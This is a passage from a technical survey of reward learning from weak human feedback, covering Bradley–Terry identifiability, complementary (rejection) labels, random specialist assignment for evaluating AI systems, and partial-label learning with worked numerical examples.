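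Whitfill and Slocum object to inferring importance from choice frequencies at all. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. The frequencies are almost identical, so Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements about the same value.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. Labellers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on ordinary choices. Part of that gain may come from learning the units of the amounts, but the amounts seem to carry information that the choices lack. Whitfill and Slocum also found that the amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution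 would. That is weaker evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, which specifies the noise in comparing a single pair, not how reward gaps are spread across pairs.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Adding the same constant c to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the best policy. That policy weights each answer by its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also sets out. The constant multiplies every weight by e^(c/β), which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

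The scale of the rewards does not cancel. At β = 0.5, a one-point lead multiplies an answer's relative odds by 7.4, and doubling all rewards raises that factor to 55. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β. Developers tune β anyway, so an unknown scale does little harm if it is the same for all prompts. But if labellers are noisier on some prompts than on others, the scale varies between prompts, and no single β can correct for it.

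The order of answers is enough to pick the best answer to one prompt, but not to pick the best model when no available model is best on every prompt. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model fixes a critical medical error, worth 100 points, and another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 points each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no algorithm using only the order of answers can always select the most preferred of the available models. Such trade-offs arise in practice. They tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the loss ended up higher than at the start on 27% of them.

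Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that would produce the same unlimited data as the true one lead to the same result in the intended use. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) similarly defines identifiability as requiring only a reward that is behaviourally equivalent to the true one. When compatible rewards do lead to different policies, a team can choose the policy that performs best under its least favourable compatible reward, as a later section discusses.

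Skalse and colleagues apply the test to tasks with several steps, where each step earns a reward and a trajectory is a complete run through the task. Demonstrations by a perfect expert reveal only which actions are best. An expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones reveals more, but two kinds of ambiguity remain:

- **Potential shaping** moves reward between steps. Suppose a system earns 10 points for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. It could instead earn 4 points for ordering a test, followed by 6 for a correct diagnosis or −4 for a wrong one, while a diagnosis without the test still earns 10 or 0. Ignoring discounting, every run that ends in a diagnosis has the same total as before.
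- **Redistribution over outcomes** moves reward between the possible results of one action. If two results are equally likely, rewards of 10 and 0 have the same average as 5 and 5.

Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories rule out redistribution, since the labeller sees which result occurred. They don't rule out potential shaping or determine the reward for steps that no run can reach. If labellers can also compare fragments of trajectories, including a single step with an empty fragment, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, because the empty fragment's total reward is zero and provides a fixed reference point. These results assume Bradley–Terry noise of known scale. Without noise, comparisons of fragments cannot determine the reward's scale, and in some tasks they determine only the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero.

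Nearly all of this ambiguity is harmless when the goal is to find the best policy in the same environment. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which reveal only the order of the outcomes. Choosing between uncertain outcomes also requires knowing how much better one is than another. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, an even chance of A or C averages 1 and is as good as B. If the rewards are 100, 1 and 0, the order is the same, but the gamble averages 50 and is better than B. Labellers could distinguish these two cases by comparing gambles instead of single outcomes.

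Ambiguity in a learned reward that does no harm in one environment can cause problems when the environment changes. Rewards of 10 and 0 for two results are equivalent to rewards of 5 and 5 only while the results are equally likely. If the first result becomes 90% likely, the averages are 9 and 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards learned from demonstrations, redistributing reward among the possible results can give the learned reward any average wherever the chances of those results change. Potential shaping, by contrast, preserves the best policies in every environment, so a reward learned from noisy comparisons of complete trajectories transfers better, as long as the new environment does not make previously unreachable steps reachable.

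### From better to good enough

Comparisons alone cannot show whether the better of two diagnoses is right. One remedy is to let labellers reject both. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat "neither" as an extra option with a reward of zero and assume the same random errors as Bradley–Terry, which gives

P(answer i chosen) = e^(rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(rⱼ)).

The reward of an answer is then the log-odds that labellers choose it over "neither". If they pick A 60% of the time, B 10% and neither 30%, then r(A) = log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 and r(B) = log(0.1/0.3) = −1.10. The rewards no longer contain an unknown constant, and a positive score means that the answer is acceptable.

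In the experiments, a system that generated 32 candidates and returned the highest-scoring one gave more than twice as many unacceptable answers as a system that generated only one. Using the zero point to decide when the system should decline to answer cut these failures by 70%. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but those pairs were discarded before training. The zero point still depends on the labellers' judgement, so a plausible but wrong diagnosis gets a positive score if they accept it.

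Two fixed thresholds can recover the scale as well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with normally distributed errors that learns a mean reward and a spread for each answer. Comparisons alone don't determine the constant or the common scale in this model, but we can recover both if we also know how often an answer passes an "acceptable" mark at 0 and an "excellent" mark at 1. For example, an answer that passes these marks 84% and 50% of the time must have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, while one that passes them 69% and 50% of the time has the same mean but twice the spread. In the paper's experiments, the threshold labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so any errors in their judgments of absolute quality could carry over to the learned rewards.

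Weakly supervised learning takes a different route, using extra information about the whole population instead of individual answers. In *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, Feng, Shu and colleagues (2020) learn to classify single examples as positive or negative from pairs in which one is more likely to be positive. They call this Pcomp classification. They assume that pairs are drawn at random and kept unless the first example is negative and the second positive. If positive means correct and half of all answers are correct, three quarters of the pairs are kept. In those pairs, two thirds of the first answers and one third of the second answers are correct.

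The two pools are therefore different mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, and Feng and colleagues separate them with the same algebra as in the previous section. With π for the share of positives, the true risk equals

E_first[ℓ(f(x), +) − π ℓ(f(x), −)] + E_second[ℓ(f(x), −) − (1 − π) ℓ(f(x), +)].

Minimising the sample version is consistent, with error shrinking at the usual rate of 1/√n, but the team has to know π. Suppose one type of answer makes up 20% of the first pool and 16% of the second. If half of all answers are correct (π = 0.5), the number of correct answers of this type is proportional to 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12 and the number of incorrect ones to 0.16 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.06, so two thirds of this type are correct. If only a fifth of all answers are correct (π = 0.2), the same calculation gives 37.5%. The two pools fit either value of π, so a classifier trained on them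 would approve this type of answer if the team used π = 0.5 and reject it if the team used π = 0.2.

An audit of a random sample of answers could supply π. The assumption about how pairs are formed is harder to satisfy. Feng and colleagues motivate the method with labellers who disagree about whether an example is positive but agree on which of two examples is more likely to be positive. In their model, however, the labeller forms the pairs from the true labels. *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference* (2023) replaces the comparison with a measure of how much more likely one example is to be positive than the other, and also derives an unbiased risk estimator.

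If quality is a number rather than just right or wrong, the team needs to know the whole distribution of values. *Uncoupled Regression from Pairwise Comparison Data* (Xu, Honda and colleagues, 2019) combines comparisons with a list of values not matched to examples. An answer at the 90th percentile beats a randomly drawn opponent 90% of the time, so comparisons give each answer's percentile, and the list gives the value at that percentile.

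The average percentile does not determine the average value. Suppose the values at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are 1, 2 and 9. One type of answer always lands at the 50th percentile and is worth 2. Another lands at the 25th or the 75th with equal chance and is worth 5 on average. If the opposing answers' percentiles are distributed symmetrically around the 50th, the two types win equally often, so comparisons cannot distinguish them. If values were uniformly distributed, both types would have the same average value. Xu and colleagues prove that their method is consistent in the uniform case and that no method can be consistent in general.

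They tested two versions with linear models and 5,000 comparisons on nine standard datasets. The better version's error was never more than 8% above that of ordinary regression on the true values. A simpler method, which ranked the examples first and then read off the values, did much worse, with a squared error of 372 compared with 22 on power-plant data. The comparisons came from the true values, so the tests didn't measure the effect of labellers' mistakes.

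### When a pairwise loss gets the order wrong

Many uses of a reward model need only the order of the answers, but a standard loss can get even that wrong with unlimited data. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) studied rankings that contradict as few preferences as possible in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*. Finding such a ranking is NP-hard in general, while a convex loss is usually quick to minimise. Unless P = NP, convex losses therefore cannot in general be consistent for this goal, meaning guaranteed to find the best ranking with unlimited data.

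They also showed that common convex losses fail in easy cases, where the preferences contain no cycles and longer chains only reinforce them. One of their examples also defeats the logistic loss that reward models use. Out of every 100 comparisons:

- A beats B 25 times, and B never beats A.
- B beats C once, and C never beats B.
- A beats C 50 times, and C beats A 24 times.

The ranking A, B, C contradicts 24 of these comparisons, the fewest possible. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.8 for A, 0 for C and −2.5 for B, which gives the ranking A, C, B, and this contradicts 25. The fit puts B last because B always loses to A, while C beats A about a third of the time, and the direct evidence that B beats C has only 1% of the weight.

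Bradley–Terry likelihood avoids this problem if the true choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons connect all the answers and the reward model can represent the true rewards. The expected loss on each pair is lowest when the score difference equals the true log-odds, and the true rewards achieve this for all pairs at once, so how often labellers compare each pair doesn't affect the limit. The example violates the model, since B's and C's records against A imply that C should usually beat B. When the model is wrong, the fit depends on which pairs labellers compare and how often. If B had beaten C 25 times instead of once, the same fit would have put B above C.

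Small violations of the Bradley–Terry model can change the ranking when there are many items. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) compares the Bradley–Terry ranking with a ranking by average win rate. The two agree if the model holds, but with n items, a deviation of order 1/√n can make them order some pair differently. Sources of violations include cyclic preferences and mixed groups of annotators. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of preference in such a group. The same problem arises when annotators have different hidden information.

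Duchi and colleagues' first remedy was a linear loss with a penalty on large scores, which in effect ranks items by wins minus losses. In the example, A scores 51, B scores −24 and C scores −27, which is the right order. This loss requires the totals to agree with the preferences between individual pairs. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2012) later restored consistency by combining many people's judgements of the same query before fitting. This isn't possible with a preference dataset that has only one comparison per prompt.

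### Why two options leave no room for weaker labels

Two of the four kinds of feedback in the opening section, rejections and candidate sets, add nothing to a forced choice between two answers. If either A or B must be the better answer, rejecting B is the same as choosing A, as Ishida and colleagues observed for two-class problems in general. A candidate set containing both A and B is correct for every pair, so it doesn't show which answer is better.

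With two classes and B rejected, the corrected loss from the previous section is ℓ_A + ℓ_B − ℓ_B = ℓ_A, the ordinary loss for the label "A". So a team that relabelled its preference data as rejections would train the same reward model.

The same thing happens with rewards. Suppose labellers choose the best answer on a list, with the same random errors as in Bradley–Terry. Each answer's chance is then e^r divided by the sum of e^r over the list. With three answers,

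P("A is not the best") = (e^(r(B)) + e^(r(C))) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)) + e^(r(C))).

Maximising this likelihood lowers A's score and raises B's and C's, but the label doesn't show whether B or C is better. If we remove C, the formula becomes σ(r(B) − r(A)), which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. With only two answers, the label "A or B" has probability 1 whatever the rewards are, so it has no effect on training. If labellers hesitate more over some kinds of pairs than others, their hesitation may be informative, but to use it, a team would need a model of when labellers hesitate.

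Rejections and candidate sets become useful when there are at least three possibilities, as with a longer list of answers. Allowing ties also creates a third outcome, because "B is not better" then means "A is better or they are equal".

A label on a single answer can also provide more information than a forced choice between two. If diagnoses A and B can each be right or wrong, there are four possible combinations. A reliable judgement that A is at least as good as B rules out only the combination in which A is wrong and B is right. The label "B is wrong" rules out both combinations in which B is right, though it leaves open whether A is right.

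The third case is an answer with several parts. If a grader says that a five-step solution has one mistake somewhere in its last three steps, those steps form a candidate set of three, even if the team is comparing only two solutions.

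## What can be learned from experts who can only rule answers out?

A single rejection identifies the right answer only when there are two options. With more, what we can learn from it depends on why the expert rejected that option instead of another wrong one. If a hospital sends most of its patients to cardiologists, "not the heart" will be the most common rejection even when other diagnoses are wrong just as often. Research on complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong, has therefore focused on assumptions about how rejections arise.

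| Assumption | What the team also needs | What the assumption buys |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrong option is equally likely to be the rejected one | Nothing further | The true risk, from rejections alone |
| The chances depend only on the true answer | The transition matrix | The right classifier in the limit |
| The number of rejections varies, but all wrong sets of a given size are equally likely | Nothing further | The true risk, with more information per question |
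| Each wrong option has its own constant rejection rate | The share of cases in which each option is correct, and cases without rejections | The true risk, without uniformity or a transition matrix |

### From uniform to uneven rejections

In 2017, Ishida and colleagues started from the uniform assumption in the first row. Under that assumption, the corrected loss derived earlier is the sum of the losses for all K options minus K − 1 times the loss for the rejected option. The paper used only losses whose sum over the options is constant, so training just maximizes the rejected option's loss. This condition excludes the log loss, which most classifiers and reward models use.

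The paper proved that the error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, but with a factor that grows with the number of classes, K. A linear model trained on 500 handwritten digits per class reached about 95% accuracy with three classes and 57% with ten. Some of that drop occurs because ten classes are harder to tell apart than three, even with ordinary labels.

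Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, extended the result to any loss, including log loss, but the corrected log loss can become negative, which a true log loss cannot. If there are four options, an expert rejects A, and the model gives A a probability of 1% and the others 33% each, the corrected loss is about −5.9. Lowering A's probability to 0.01% reduces the loss to about −15. A flexible network can therefore keep lowering its training loss by memorising which options were rejected and giving them ever smaller probabilities. On handwritten digits, a linear model's estimated risk fell below zero after about 100 passes through the data, and its test accuracy peaked at about the same point. The paper proposes preventing the estimate from going negative, or reversing the training step when it does. Without this fix, the estimate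 is still useful for comparing finished models when a team has no true labels.

*Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* drops the assumption that annotators are equally likely to rule out any wrong class. An annotator who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs will tend to label a picture of a meerkat "not a monkey". The method assumes that such habits depend on the true class but not on the individual picture, and then applies forward correction. To estimate the transition matrix, the paper proposes collecting perhaps ten obvious examples of each class. These are easy to find for meerkats, but, as noted earlier, there may be none for hard diagnoses. Experts may also label obvious cases differently from the rest.

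Experts can often reject more than one option. Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, derived the corrected loss for this case. With four options it is:

| Rejected options | Corrected loss |
|---|---|
| A | ℓ_B + ℓ_C + ℓ_D − 2ℓ_A |
| A and D | ℓ_B + ℓ_C − ½(ℓ_A + ℓ_D) |
| A, C and D | ℓ_B |

The negative terms shrink as rejections accumulate, and with three rejections the loss is the ordinary loss for B. Feng and colleagues argue that splitting a set into single rejections dilutes the information. It doesn't for this loss, because averaging the corrected losses for "not A" and "not D" gives exactly the second row. Splitting does matter for a loss such as the negative logarithm of the total probability left to the surviving options.

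A team can produce suitable data by asking experts whether a randomly chosen set of answers contains the right one and keeping the sets that get a "no". *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) also uses the sets that get a "yes", and derives one risk from both kinds of reply.

The last assumption in the table comes from *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) and is also described in Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey. Experts may reject some wrong options more often than others, but the chance that they reject a given option must be the same in every case where that option is wrong. Suppose diagnosis A is correct for 40% of all patients and experts reject it for 30%. They then reject A for half of the 60% who do not have it. If they reject A for 10% of patients with certain findings, the assumption implies that 20% of those patients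 do not have A.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Consistent Multi-Label Classification Under Inexact Supervision*, write the risk for one option in a form that shows where each ingredient enters:

risk = E_all[ℓ(right)] + (1 − π) E_rejected[ℓ(wrong) − ℓ(right)],

where π is the share of cases in which the option is right. The first term treats the option as right in every case. The second replaces that loss in the share 1 − π of cases where the option is wrong, with the rejected cases serving as a random sample of them. The formula needs no transition matrix, but it does need π. In the example, if A were correct in 55% of all cases instead of 40%, the same 10% rejection rate would mean that 15% of the patients do not have A. Methods exist for estimating π from the rejections and the remaining cases, but they need a further assumption.

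In medical terms, there must be a recognisable group of patients who never have A. The rejection rate in that group is then the rate at which experts reject A when it is wrong, and π can be derived from that rate.

### What happens with real annotators and long lists

Most of this work tested its methods on rejections that a computer drew from known labels. *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) collected rejections from people instead. Crowdworkers saw an image with four randomly chosen labels and picked one that did not apply. In a ten-class dataset, they preferred to reject easily recognised things such as "pizza" and "torch" over "cardigan" or "alp". Across the four datasets, between 2.8% and 5.2% of the rejections named the true class.

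On a ten-class version of the CIFAR image dataset, forward correction reached 64% accuracy when a computer drew the rejections uniformly and 35% when people made them. Supplying the measured transition matrix raised accuracy with human rejections only to 38%, while training on true labels gave 83%. Removing the wrong rejections closed most of the gap. People rejected the true class 3.9% of the time. Rejecting one of the ten classes at random would be wrong only 10% of the time, so by that standard the errors remove 39% of the signal.

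These results also relied on true labels to choose the training settings. Choosing the settings with rejections alone lowered accuracy by up to about five points. *CAVA* (2026), a method for judging which rejections are useful for training, still analyses and simulates uniform rejections and assumes a small set of true labels is available for judging them.

Long lists are harder still, because rejecting one of 100 options leaves 99. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) report about 6% accuracy on a 100-class dataset with uniform rejections, and 46% with deliberately uneven ones. A pretrained network grouped similar images, and an AI annotator chose a rejection from the same four labels for every image in a group. "Not a truck" is then informative because "truck" is an option for only a few groups. Much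 of that information presumably comes from the grouping, not from the annotator's judgement. The method would help with hard questions only if a model could already group cases that share an answer.

### Sending each question to a random specialist

Yin and colleagues assign questions to specialists at random, which also makes the rejections uniform. A "yes" from the chosen specialist gives a true label and a "no" gives a rejection.

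Suppose a question has four options and the answer is B, lymphoma. Each of the four specialists has a one-in-four chance of receiving the question, and three of them would say no. If the reply is "no", each wrong option has a (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3 chance of being the one ruled out, however common each disease is. The chance of a "yes" is one in four for every question, so neither the confirmed nor the rejected questions are unusually easy.

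Ordinary referrals would break this, because a hospital sends patients to the specialist whose field looks most plausible, and a wrong AI diagnosis often looks plausible too. Suppose the AI system is right 70% of the time, and its wrong diagnoses match the rejected diagnosis half the time instead of a third of the time. It then avoids the rejected diagnosis in 85% of cases, and the correction from the opening section gives an estimated accuracy of 55%.

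For K options, the avoidance rate q and the accuracy a satisfy

q = a + (1 − a)(K − 2)/(K − 1), so a = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With K = 4 and q = 0.9, this gives the accuracy of 0.7 from the opening section. Multiplying by K − 1 also multiplies the sampling error. With n rejections, the variance of the estimate is

(K − 1)² q(1 − q)/n = (a + K − 2)(1 − a)/n,

compared with a(1 − a)/n for n true labels. Dividing one by the other shows that 1 + (K − 2)/a rejections are as informative as one true label:

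| Options | Accuracy | Rejections worth one true label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 12.4 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 71 |

In the last row, 300 rejections would give a standard error of 19 percentage points for an accuracy of 20%.

The protocol needs a specialist for every option. A team with that many specialists can instead put the same question to each in turn until one says yes or only one option is left.

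This takes 2.25 queries on average with four options and 8.4 with sixteen. Counting the true labels it also produces, random assignment needs 2.25 queries as well to get one true label's worth of information with four options and 70% accuracy, but 13.2 with sixteen options and 20% accuracy. Spreading the queries over many questions therefore wastes the specialists' time when the list is long and the system is weak.

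### Combining rejections with true labels

Because random assignment yields both kinds of label, Yin and colleagues combine the two accuracy estimates, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. Suppose accuracy is 70%, and 400 four-option questions produce 100 confirmations and 300 rejections. The variances are 0.0021 for the estimate from confirmations and 0.0027 for the estimate from rejections, so the first gets 56% of the weight. The combined estimate has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for confirmations alone. In practice, a team has to estimate the weights, and doing so from the same data introduces a small bias that disappears as the data grow. A maximum-likelihood estimate gives nearly the same results.

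Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on multiple-choice benchmarks answered by small OpenAI models. The samples had 300 true labels, or 120 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The mixture added K − 1 rejections for every true label. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs, with the average standard error within a run:

| Benchmark | Options | Full dataset | True labels | Equally many rejections | Mixture |
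|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA-USMLE | 4 | 92.7 | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5 | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2 | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 5 | 83.9 | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

On average, the mixture was 1.4 points from the full-dataset figure, compared with 1.9 for true labels alone. That difference is weak evidence because there were only three runs, and on GPQA the mixture was further from the full-dataset figure than true labels alone. The standard errors are stronger evidence, and they behave as the formulas predict.

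Two further datasets resemble the intended use more closely. EDINET-Bench asks which of 16 industries a Japanese financial report comes from, and Medical Abstracts asks which category of disease a paper is about. Here the rejections-only estimate also used K − 1 rejections per true label:

| Dataset | True labels | Rejections only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDINET-Bench | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |
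| EDINET-Bench, extended | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |
| Medical Abstracts | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |

On EDINET-Bench, even fifteen rejections per true label left more than twice the standard error.

The researchers generated all the rejections in these experiments from the known answers instead of collecting them from specialists, so every rejection was correct and the uniform assumption held by design. The tables confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show how reliably cardiologists or industry analysts reject wrong answers.

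### Can rejections train a system?

Yin and colleagues also used rejections to improve AI systems. ADAS and AFlow are programs that search for good workflows, meaning sequences of prompts and steps for a language model. They normally score each candidate workflow by its accuracy on validation questions. The researchers replaced this score with one based on rejections, either the raw avoidance rate q or the corrected accuracy, and reported whichever did better. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on all three benchmarks. Test accuracy with each score was:

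| Benchmark | ADAS, raw | ADAS, corrected | AFlow, raw | AFlow, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| MATH | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical Abstracts | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

The raw score averages 66.5% and the corrected score 66.2%. Picking the better of the two each time gives 67.7%, but a team could not do that without true labels.

Yin and colleagues attribute the differences to the correction's larger variance, but the correction is an increasing linear function, so it can't change which candidate ranks first on the same labels. Suppose one workflow avoids the rejected option on 72 of 88 questions and another on 69. Their raw scores are 81.8% and 78.4%, and their corrected scores are 45.5% and 35.2%. The correction triples both the gap and the noise. Raw and corrected scores can lead to different workflows only for some other reason, such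 as chance events in separate searches or a search rule that responds to the size of the scores. The correction does matter when a team combines rejections with true labels or compares questions with different numbers of options, because the raw scores are then on different scales.

The same reasoning applies to training a policy. With four options, the corrected reward is 1 for avoiding the rejected option and −2 for choosing it. A correct answer always receives 1, and a wrong one receives 0 on average. With an uncorrected reward of 1 or 0, the averages are 1 and 2/3, so the gap is a third as large. Changing the scale of the rewards is equivalent to changing β, so using the uncorrected reward has the same effect as tripling β with the corrected one.

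The experiment therefore supports using rejections to choose between workflows, but it doesn't show that the correction helps. The winners were compared with hand-designed workflows, which doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rejections and how much from the programs' ability to write good candidates. Neither program trained a reward model or changed a language model's weights. The scores were also noisy. With 88 rejections and an accuracy near 47%, the corrected score has a standard error of 12 points, and picking the highest of many such scores favours candidates that scored well by chance.

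### From fixed options to reward models

The theory applies most directly to a reward model that scores a fixed list of options, only one of which is correct. If the scores give option k probability p_k and rejections are uniform, the forward-corrected loss for "not k" is −log(1 − p_k) plus a constant. Training on this loss recovers the probability of each option under the conditions set out earlier for forward correction.

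Open-ended questions don't come with a list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that complementary labels may be ill-defined for them, and suggest turning some into multiple choice. In debugging, for example, the engineers responsible for each component could say whether the fault lies in theirs. A team could also build a list from several answers that the policy generates, but all of them might be wrong. If they are, every specialist says no, and the system's answer matches the rejected one a quarter of the time. The formula then gives 3 × 0.75 − 2 = 0.25, an estimated accuracy of 25% when the true accuracy is zero. The team can detect this problem by checking the share of "yes" replies, which should be a quarter if every list of four contains exactly one correct answer. A lower share means that some lists have no correct answer or that specialists are rejecting correct ones.

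The opposite error occurs when a question has several correct answers. If two of four options are correct, a wrong choice matches the rejected option half the time instead of a third, and the formula again gives 55% when the true accuracy is 70%. The option-by-option risk of Wang, Ma and colleagues avoids this because it doesn't assume that only one option is right. They also derive a version that penalises scoring a wrong option above a right one, which is closer to what a reward model needs. Both versions require that experts never reject a correct option.

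Specialists may rule out a correct answer when it looks unfamiliar. Suppose each specialist overlooks 10% of the cases in their own field, and the AI system is right 70% of the time. With four options, the formula estimates the system's accuracy at 64% if it is equally accurate on the overlooked cases, 61% if it gets all of them right, and 71% if it gets all of them wrong. A system that shares the specialists' blind spots therefore scores higher than an equally accurate one that does not. Random assignment does not prevent this.

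### Training on rejected answers only

When a team has only rejected answers and no list of alternatives, the simplest approach is to train the policy to make those answers less likely. If the loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the rejected answer, every policy that never gives that answer achieves the minimum. One such policy gives the correct answer, and another produces gibberish that nobody has rejected because nobody has seen it. Random specialists eventually reject every wrong option on a fixed list, but people can reject an open-ended answer only after a system has produced it.

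If training penalizes moving away from the reference policy, the relative probabilities of the answers that evaluators haven't ruled out come entirely from that policy, not from the evaluators. Suppose the reference policy gives A 50%, B 20%, C 20% and D 10%. If training removes A and changes as little else as possible, B, C and D get 40%, 40% and 20%, which keeps their original 2:2:1 ratio.

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, train a language model on human-rejected answers and use the model's own answers as a contrast. Such a contrast can show how common each kind of answer is overall, which the rejected answers alone cannot. Suppose 60% of the rejected answers are short and the rest are long. Short answers could be worse, or the model could just write more of them. If 75% of all its answers are short, long answers are rejected at twice the rate of short ones.

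If evaluators are equally likely to reject any wrong answer, this comparison ranks the two types correctly, but it does not show how good either type is. If 40% of all answers are wrong, then 32% of the short answers and 64% of the long ones are wrong. If 60% are wrong, the figures are 48% and 96%. The rejected answers and the comparison are the same in both cases, so the team again needs the overall share of wrong answers from another source.

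## What can be learned when the best answer is only known to be in a set?

A general physician who cannot diagnose a woman with fever, night sweats and weight loss may still be able to narrow the answer to lymphoma or tuberculosis. When the list of possible diagnoses is long, this rules out far more of them than rejecting a single diagnosis would. Whether a model trained on such answers can learn to choose between the remaining candidates depends on which wrong diagnoses repeatedly appear alongside the right one.

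### How often a wrong answer accompanies the right one

Photograph captions pose the same problem. If a picture shows three people and the caption lists three names, each face has three candidate names. A learner can identify someone who appears in other pictures with different companions, because only that person's name is in all the captions, but it cannot tell apart two people who always appear together.

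Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, turned this into a number, the ambiguity degree ε. It is the largest probability that a particular wrong label accompanies the right one:

ε = max P(z is in the set | case x, true label y), over all cases x, true labels y and wrong labels z.

Suppose the physician always includes the true diagnosis and never adds any particular wrong one more than 60% of the time, so ε = 0.6. Whenever a model picks a wrong diagnosis, there is at least a 40% chance that its pick lies outside the physician's set. Therefore

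(1 − ε) × true error rate ≤ share of picks outside the set ≤ true error rate.

If 2% of a model's picks fall outside the sets, its true error rate is at most 2% / 0.4 = 5%. The earlier rule that specialists reject each wrong diagnosis at least 10% of the time is the same condition with ε at most 0.9.

Even small sets can have a large ε. With four options and one extra candidate per set, ε can be as low as 1/3 if the physician varies the extra candidate evenly, but it is 1 if the physician always adds tuberculosis when lymphoma is the best answer.

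Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, proved that a model can learn the right answers whenever ε is below 1 and one of the available classifiers makes no errors (the realisable case). The learner chooses any classifier whose answers always lie in the given sets. If ε = 0.6 and a bad classifier is wrong in at least 5% of cases, each random example rules it out with a probability of at least 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so the probability that it remains after n examples is at most 0.98ⁿ. With a million classifiers, the probability that any bad one remains is at most 1,000,000 × 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 1% after about 910 examples. With true labels, about 360 would do. At ε = 0.99 the same argument requires about 37,000 examples, and at ε = 1 no number is enough. Liu and Dietterich extend the result to infinite families of classifiers that are not too flexible.

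They also show that ε below 1 is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Tuberculosis could accompany lymphoma in every set without preventing learning if no available classifier confused the two. Learning fails when some available classifier is sometimes wrong but always picks from the set. A large neural network can represent almost any classifier, so a team that uses one should expect such classifiers to be available.

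The bound is still useful when a few cases are too ambiguous to learn from. If ε is 0.6 in all but 5% of cases, Cour and colleagues' result adds five percentage points to the bound, so the model with 2% of its picks outside the sets has an error rate of at most 10%. They tested their training method on the television series *Lost*, where the screenplay shows who is in a scene but not which face is whose. The method misnamed 6% of faces when there were 8 characters to choose from and 13% when there were 32.

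### Choosing within the set during training

The simplest way to train on a set is to average the losses of all its members, but this also pulls the model towards the wrong ones. *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* uses only the smallest of those losses:

L(prediction, S) = min ℓ(prediction, y), over all y in S.

The model then has to match only one member of each set. If the loss counts errors, the best prediction is the label that appears in the most sets. The paper proves that this recovers the true classifier if, for every case, the right label is the only one that belongs to all the sets evaluators might give. The result also holds for other losses, including losses on whole rankings.

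Minimising over the set is hard with a neural network because, if its early guess is wrong, it trains on that guess and becomes more confident in it. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*, therefore replace the minimum with weights. All candidates start with equal weights. After that, a candidate's weight is the model's probability for it divided by the model's total for the set. If the model gives B 50% and C 30%, "B or C" counts as 62.5% B and 37.5% C. They prove that the minimum loss leads to the right classifier if ε is below 1 and each case has one fixed answer, but the proof does not cover the weighted version they run.

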